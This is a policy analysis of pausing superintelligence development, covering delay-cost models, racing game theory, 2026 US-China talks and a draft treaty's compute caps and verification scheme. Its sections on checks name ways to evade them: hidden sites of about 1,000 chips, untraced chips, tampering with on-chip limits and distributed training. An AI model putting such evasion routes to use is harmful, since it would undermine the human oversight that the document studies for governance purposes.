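Delaying superintelligence by a year could cause as many deaths if its medical benefits arrived gradually as if they arrived at once. Suppose it prevents 5% of deaths in its first year, 10% in its second and all of them by its twentieth. A year's delay then results in 3 million more deaths in each of 20 years, or 60 million in total. The loss is smaller only if later deaths count for less, or if ordinary medicine would have prevented some of them in the meantime. Grace suggests that narrower AI systems could provide some of the medical gains, which would also reduce the loss from waiting.

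Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a short delay would barely affect them. But waiting also prolongs other dangers that a superintelligence might remove. If engineered pandemics, for example, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the halt has to reduce AI risk by about another 0.1 percentage points to compensate, which is more than the 0.06 points needed to offset the deaths from the delay.

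The calculation also changes if only part of the halt lowers the risk. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 1 point in the first six months and then stalls. A six-month halt loses about 0.37 points and is worthwhile, but a two-year halt loses 1.46 points for the same gain. Each extra month is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.06 points.

### Bostrom's estimate of the best delay

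Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives and considers only people who already exist. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because their risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it gives a longer expected life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

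Those limits compare launching now with never launching. A moratorium requires a different comparison, between launching now and launching later. If the risk starts at *p* and falls continuously at rate *r*, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

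| Annual fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The annual falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

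Bostrom's results depend heavily on the death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.7%, because much of the world's population is young. Using that rate in his formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to nearly 12 years. This calculation overstates the case for waiting, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. But the best delay would probably still be several years, so his model supports longer pauses than the published results suggest.

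In Bostrom's other adjustments, people lose less by waiting if they care less about distant years, and more if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. His adjustment that gives priority to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left to wait.

Critics mainly object to what the model leaves out. In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another pointed out that a badly aligned AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the model's narrow viewpoint as a complete account of ethics, but that working out its implications is still useful. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls Bostrom's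 paper an argument for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards advanced AI, but not his support for a pause before deployment.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for higher living standards. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Using AI is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of average annual consumption, is less than the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 in this case. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption, so using AI is worthwhile under these assumptions.

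As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to extra consumption. The faster this happens, the sooner they should stop using AI. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer, but would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefits of extra consumption diminish faster and have an upper limit, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, so they should not use AI at all.

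Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI. Under one of his cautious assumptions about well-being, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% annual growth. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%. If AI halves the death rate as well as producing 10% growth, the limit rises to 29%. The prospect of medical breakthroughs is therefore a much better argument against a halt than the prospect of wealth.

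Giving more weight to the future in this model pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if there are no medical gains, because more future well-being is at stake. If there are medical gains, it can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because every future generation would also live longer. This seems to contradict the break-even sum because Jones compares adoption with permanent refusal. A temporary pause would not deprive most future generations of longer lives, so his result is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause.

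Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Spending money might also provide some of the same safety with less delay. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists his newer paper on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI.

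### Ending the halt

A halt could last longer than its supporters intended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger may seem more important than the distant benefits, so officials postpone the launch again. This could happen even if everyone is rational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may make the same choice.

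Belrose expects ending a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. Belrose also worries that a global government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Grace finds it hard to believe that AI research would never restart and thinks any delay would probably be finite.

But a finite delay can be very long. One of Grace's own examples of technological restraint is the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. During that time the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

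A small chance that a moratorium lasts far longer than planned can add more expected delay than the planned pause itself. On a simple break-even calculation, a two-year halt must lower the risk from AI by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. A 10% chance that it lasts 50 years instead adds 4.8 years to the expected delay and raises the required reduction by about 3.5 points.

If a moratorium ended too soon, people would have gone without the benefits of more advanced AI for a time, but the risk might have barely fallen, and developers would have a stock of better chips and algorithms ready to use. Bostrom also warns that a pause that comes too early may seem pointless, which would make people less willing to accept another when it could do more good. Extinction can't be reversed, whereas a later government could lift a halt that had gone on too long, unless the system enforcing it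 had become too powerful to challenge.

A halt of a few months seems more likely to end too soon than to become permanent, because companies, investors and customers would all press for new models. The risk that a halt becomes permanent is greater under a strong international authority. Competition would normally push governments to resume, but if everyone complies, no rival moves ahead and that pressure largely disappears.

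## Whether rival states would keep to a pause

After the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Other critics go further and expect each state to break a joint pause, even one that would leave all of them better off.

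### Two kinds of game

One way to test that claim is with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two states must each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause. Promises don't help, because each state gains by breaking them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes how the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978 applied this logic to arms races. Each state has a reason to arm regardless of what others do, and no authority above them can enforce an agreement to stop.

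In a trust game, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Both outcomes are stable, and a state that wants a pause will still race if it expects its rival to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. A moratorium on superintelligence could be either, depending on how much each state fears losing control compared with losing the race.

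### A model of the choice

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when each game applies. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but anyone can check the results using the formulas in the appendix.

The model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each chooses once. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses stops for long enough to make its system safe, then continues. A safe win is worth 1. Four variables determine the rest:

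- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The **winner's advantage** (*W*) runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so it gets nothing if the winner takes all.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** (*C*) falls on both states, whichever of them built it.
- **Technological uncertainty** (σ) reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead is less likely to decide the race.

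If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which counts as a 0.15 shift of the gap in its favor.

The model has four possible results, which the paper calls "worlds":

- **Harmony:** both states pause, because catastrophe would cost so much that racing isn't worth the risk.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
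- **Trust:** a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and expectations decide which one happens.
- **Subversion:** the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

### A worked case with equal rivals

This simplified illustration applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states. The winner takes all, and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

If both states pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so its expected payoff is 0.765 − 0.135*C*. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

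| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.63 | 0.09 | −2.61 |
| Pause | Race | 0.1 − 0.135*C* | −0.035 | −0.575 | −3.275 |
| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.275 | −0.325 | −3.325 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, the best reply is to copy the rival, and the game is a trust game. When *C* is 25, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

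The stable outcomes change at two values of *C*. The first is about 1.96, where 0.765 − 0.135*C* equals 0.5, and the second is about 21.7, where 0.1 − 0.135*C* equals 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Below the first value, racing is the only stable outcome. Between the two, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable.

The second threshold is so much higher because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, but cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 10%. A government would accept this only if it considered catastrophe extremely harmful.

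In the trust game, pausing can have the higher expected payoff even if a state isn't certain that its rival will pause too. With a *C* of 5, the state needs to think there is at least a 38% chance that the rival will pause. The chance required falls as both governments fear catastrophe more, from 80% with a *C* of 2.5 to 14% with a *C* of 10.

A *C* of 1.96 is not especially high. It means that the loss in going from defeat to catastrophe is about twice the gain in going from defeat to victory. A leader who thought a catastrophe would kill everyone might well put *C* above that, unless they considered a rival's supremacy almost as bad as extinction. So if both governments accepted the 15% figure, it would be hard to argue that a joint pause must be against their interests.

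### What moves states from one result to another

Changing one assumption at a time in the worked case gives different thresholds:

| Assumption changed | Joint racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below | Pausing is always best if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 21.7 |
| A safe loser keeps 30% of the value (*W* = 0.7) | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| More uncertainty, so a lone racer wins 82% of the time (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
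| Still more, so a lone racer wins 68% of the time (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | 7.9 | 75 |
| A state that pauses alone can never win | 2.3 | No value is high enough |
| The risk is 30% when both race, 15% when one does | 1.5 | 1.96 |

Pausing is more attractive to rival states when winning the race would bring a smaller advantage, because they have less to fear from losing. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing ahead is then less likely to lead to a win.

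The last two rows vary assumptions that the paper holds fixed. In the paper, a pausing state keeps some chance of finishing first. The moratorium that campaigners want would require a state to stop work on superintelligence altogether, so a lone racer would almost certainly win. A state that paused alone would then not lower the risk at all, and harmony would be impossible however bad the catastrophe. The paper also assigns the same 15% risk to a lone racer and to two competing racers. If competition makes both careless, a state that pauses also makes its rival's race safer, and harmony becomes much easier to reach. Because the upper threshold depends so heavily on these assumptions, little can be inferred from it about real governments. The lower threshold changes much less in these two cases.

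A large capability gap can produce subversion. Suppose *C* is 4 and the front-runner would win 90% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%. Racing is then worth 0.125 to the laggard, while pausing is worth only 0.1. The front-runner still does better by pausing (0.2) than by racing as well (0.165).

US chip export controls are meant to widen this gap. In the model, a wider gap makes it easier for the front-runner to accept a pause but harder for the laggard. In the 90% example, the laggard would keep to a joint pause only if *C* were above about 4.3, compared with 1.96 for an equal rival. The controls could therefore make the US more willing to agree to a pause but China less willing.

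### Where the assumptions are weakest

For a pause to hold, the two governments have to agree roughly on the danger. Suppose both put *C* at 5, but one puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and the other at 1%. The sceptical government races, because at 1% racing alone is the better choice unless *C* is above about 43. The worried one then does better by racing too, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race. President Trump has said he has no concerns about extinction.

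Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order, the international declaration at Britain's AI safety summit that year and the safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but much of it comes from the United States and Britain, and it is mostly about testing and research. A government can fund a safety institute and still want to win the AI race. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

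Real governments don't know each other's payoffs. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be terrible might still race, solely because it believes its rival disagrees. The paper assumes that both players know *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be, and leaves differing beliefs for later work.

States also contain people and companies with competing interests. A president facing an election in two years may care more about jobs and share prices than about a risk ten years away, and a company may want to continue after its government has agreed to stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that these domestic conflicts could lead to choices that are bad for the country as a whole.

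The paper assumes two players because computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries. More players would probably make a pause harder, since a third could continue while the first two stopped. The paper also assumes the race ends when somebody wins. But the loser might build its own superintelligence later with fewer precautions, so even a safe win might not remove the danger.

Cooperation could be easier in a repeated game, where states choose again and again whether to keep pausing. If a state can detect cheating and resume its own work, a cheating rival gains only the time before it is caught, so the means of checking compliance matter a great deal. But Roussel and colleagues also expect each state to stop pausing once further safety work is worth less than getting ahead. A state that expects its rival to leave near the end of the pause has a reason to leave slightly earlier.

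### How earlier models differ

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of this race, according to Roussel and colleagues. In the model, competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, and they give up more as competition grows. Knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because a competitor that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut back on safety.

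Armstrong's model already contained equivalents of harmony and preemption. Roussel and colleagues got the other two results by limiting states to racing or pausing and by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. Allowing the greater harm is easy to justify if the catastrophe could be extinction. Limiting states to two options leaves out the policy that the United States seems most likely to choose, which is to continue development with more safety work. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding this as a third option.

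Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman were more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). As Roussel and colleagues describe it, they argued that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. Mutual restraint would then be the only sound strategy for rational states. In the worked case, the game is a trust dilemma for any *C* between 1.96 and 21.7. The model leaves out the risk of war, which would make racing even less attractive. But a trust dilemma can also end in a race, so their argument supports the claim that a pause could last, but not that states would start one.

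### Pausing alone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They support a worldwide halt, so they have no obvious reason to understate what a narrower one could achieve.

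More recent figures suggest that the American lead may be shorter. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough measure of the American lead.

Public benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably more reliable. These figures cover only released models, so they leave out any stronger ones that companies keep for their own use.

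Catching up with a leader that has stopped is also easier than passing it. A follower can learn from the leader's products and published research, but it has to find the next improvements itself. Its progress also depends on access to chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American policy at the time, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite export controls.

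The objection to pausing alone is strong for long halts but much weaker for short ones. If the United States leads by six months, it could stop for three and still be ahead. Such a halt would give researchers some time and show that American leaders were willing to stop. That could persuade China to join if each side prefers to stop when the other does (a trust game). If each side prefers to continue whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma), China would use the time to catch up. A unilateral halt of two years would almost certainly give up the lead, and a Chinese model could still cause a catastrophe.

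### What the 2026 talks produced

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts.

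The governments described the agreement differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

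On 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted to use the dialogue to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

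After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said the leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI. Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

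The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions, which would be much narrower. A strike on a single vehicle might be covered by the first version but not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

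Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a commitment to pause AI development, but the incident channel could affect whether they ever do. If each reports serious losses of control, they will have more evidence in common about how dangerous racing is, and their estimates of the risk may converge. Sharing detailed test results could show a laggard exactly how close it is to the lead, which is a danger in Armstrong's model. Sharing only the test methods would mostly avoid this. Neither kind of exchange would show either government whether a developer in the other country had started a forbidden training run.

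## How an international halt would be written and checked

To find out whether a rival has started a forbidden training run, a government needs to know where the rival's AI chips are and what they are being used for. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty meant to provide both kinds of information. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet and suggest approaching it in stages. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

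### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The main rules are:

- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a new model, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> to train an existing model further.
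- Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and members normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement.
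- Members forbid or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.
- Members answer violations with sanctions and visa bans first. As a last resort they may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres.

People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The upper limit is strict, at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap training, at levels from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

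The clause on force is the most dangerous part of the draft. Under it, members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Scher and colleagues argue that states already use force this way, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But a country outside the agreement has made no such promise, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war regardless of the treaty.

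### How the chip rule supports the training rule

A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for a training run, in operations, as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments.

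Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's upper limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

Outsiders can't see how many operations a company has used, but they have some chance of finding its chips. An H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 18 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips do faster, and get about 7 days and 2 years. On either estimate, someone with a legal, unmonitored group of chips could pass the lower threshold within three weeks but would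 need years to reach the forbidden level.

Larger groups get there much sooner, and they are not all easy to find:

| H100s at the site | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
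| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

A site with 1,000 chips is the awkward case. It could break the upper limit in a month, and satellites might well miss it.

A developer might also try to link many small groups of chips over the internet. Sixty-three groups of 16 have 1,008 chips in total, so they would also need about a month if the connections didn't slow them down. The draft forbids this and bans research into training methods that would make it easier. But researchers at Google DeepMind had already shown in 2025 that developers can train a model across separate sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need.

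### What each check finds and misses

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that don't match factory and sales records | Smuggled chips and older ones with poor records |
| On-site inspection | Forbidden work, or undeclared chips, at a known site | Sites nobody has found |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and large ones in disguise |
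| On-chip mechanisms | Use beyond what a licence allows | Chips without the feature, or whose owners have tampered with it |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what researchers and officials say | People who lie well or whom nobody thinks to ask |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects in places no inspector can enter | Small, loyal teams |

A register works best for new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and three companies make most of the specialised memory. China's chip industry is growing, but its factories are large and hard to hide.

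Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder but might still be unable to account for around a million chips. If a government had gathered 1% of those missing chips in one place, and they were about as fast as H100s, it could pass the upper limit in three days.

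At a declared site, inspectors could watch through tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to check that the results matched. If the inspectors still had doubts, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is enough to control known sites, since inspectors can always fall back on cutting the power.

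The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because each worries most about the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no right of refusal, although no state has ever used its challenge procedure. Blocking an inspection under the AI treaty would at least look suspicious, and both countries could still use their own satellites and spies.

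Satellites are good at finding sites with 10,000 H100s or more. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually heavy cooling for a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Power records are less specific. They can help inspectors decide where to look but can't show what is inside, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load.

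Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the test didn't include anyone trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Secret sites are therefore the strongest technical objection to the treaty. The checks would make a secret project smaller, slower and riskier, but they couldn't prove that none existed.

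### The compute pause button

The draft depends on people on site because today's chips can't reliably report their own activity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving more of the enforcement into the hardware. Its "compute pause button" would combine limits inside the chips with registries, identity checks on cloud customers, production quotas and export controls.

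Offline licensing is the mechanism closest to an off switch. Each chip gets a licence for a set number of operations and stops, or slows down sharply, when it has used them up. The owner then has to ask an authority for a new licence. By refusing renewals, the authority could halt large training runs even on chips with no internet connection.

If each licence covered 10<sup>21</sup> operations, an H100 would use it up in about 29 days. But a thousand licensed chips working together could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the same time without any of them exceeding its licence. The authority would therefore have to know which chips were working together, as well as how many operations each had performed.

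Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add a basic version of on-chip limits within a year by updating the chips' built-in software. A well-funded owner could probably tamper with it, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could simply refuse the update. A sturdier version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that checks its work, but developing it would take several years of research. If a halt began soon, inspectors would have to do most of the checking. On-chip limits could later replace some inspectors and make the system less intrusive.

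### Policing research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. A specialised project, such as a program that reads medical scans, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general-purpose AI.

These rules are much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's first author, lists 28 possible methods. It also cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the draft lets anyone own without monitoring.

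Several things would still slow down a secret research group. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big training runs to find out which ones work. Inspectors at monitored sites would check the training code for unfamiliar methods, so using the results of forbidden research there would be risky. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the right skills, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

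Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families, who may need it because the government running a secret project would also have the power to punish them. Interviews could help confirm a tip, but researchers would be less frank if their own government oversaw the interview.

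Verification works less well once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but few people, leaving few potential whistleblowers and few staff to interview. Governments would have to monitor what people ask AI models to do, but users could disguise forbidden work as something else.

Monitoring on that scale would be easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspectors could leak secrets. To limit these risks, an international judge could approve searches, and software that scans a company's code could report only suspected violations.

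Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people could end up with unrivalled power. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is expected soon, but much less persuasive otherwise. Even if it is right, it doesn't justify more surveillance than a halt needs. A chip register mainly affects companies, while software on researchers' computers would record the daily work of thousands of people. The case for controlling chips is therefore stronger than the case for policing research, though chip limits would gradually stop working without research controls.

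### Limits that go out of date

Scher and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, roughly the rate Epoch AI estimated. At that rate, to keep models at the same level, governments would have to lower the upper limit from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years and 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> after four. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about three weeks, so by then the chip rule would no longer help enforce the training rule.

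The technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. They could also reduce the number of chips allowed outside monitored sites. But inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of the system.

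The research ban is meant to slow this decline, and it would if Scher's guess about effort is roughly right, but it couldn't rule out a sudden drop. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

The draft's numbers are based on the algorithms of mid-2025 and are already out of date. If algorithms have kept improving at the draft's rate since then, the limit with the same effect in December 2026 would be roughly 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

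Existing models are a bigger difficulty. The draft mostly controls training, because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building better ones. That may have changed, given METR's finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If governments signed the draft today, people could keep running models that might help them find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and said it would require more invasive controls. Their basic design could still work, but a 2026 version would need lower limits and much closer monitoring of how people use existing models.

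### Who can end the agreement, and how

The draft sets no end date for the halt. It suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and expert agreement that the methods work. The Executive Council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of them set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had done its job. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. Finke then compared several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute:

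- A fixed end date is easy to check, but the risk may not have fallen by then, and developers could spend the time preparing to race.
- A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.
- Progress in safety research is closest to what matters, but nobody has agreed on how to measure it.
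- A council of experts could judge that progress, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks and resent having to follow it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which would need the member states' approval. If the states couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

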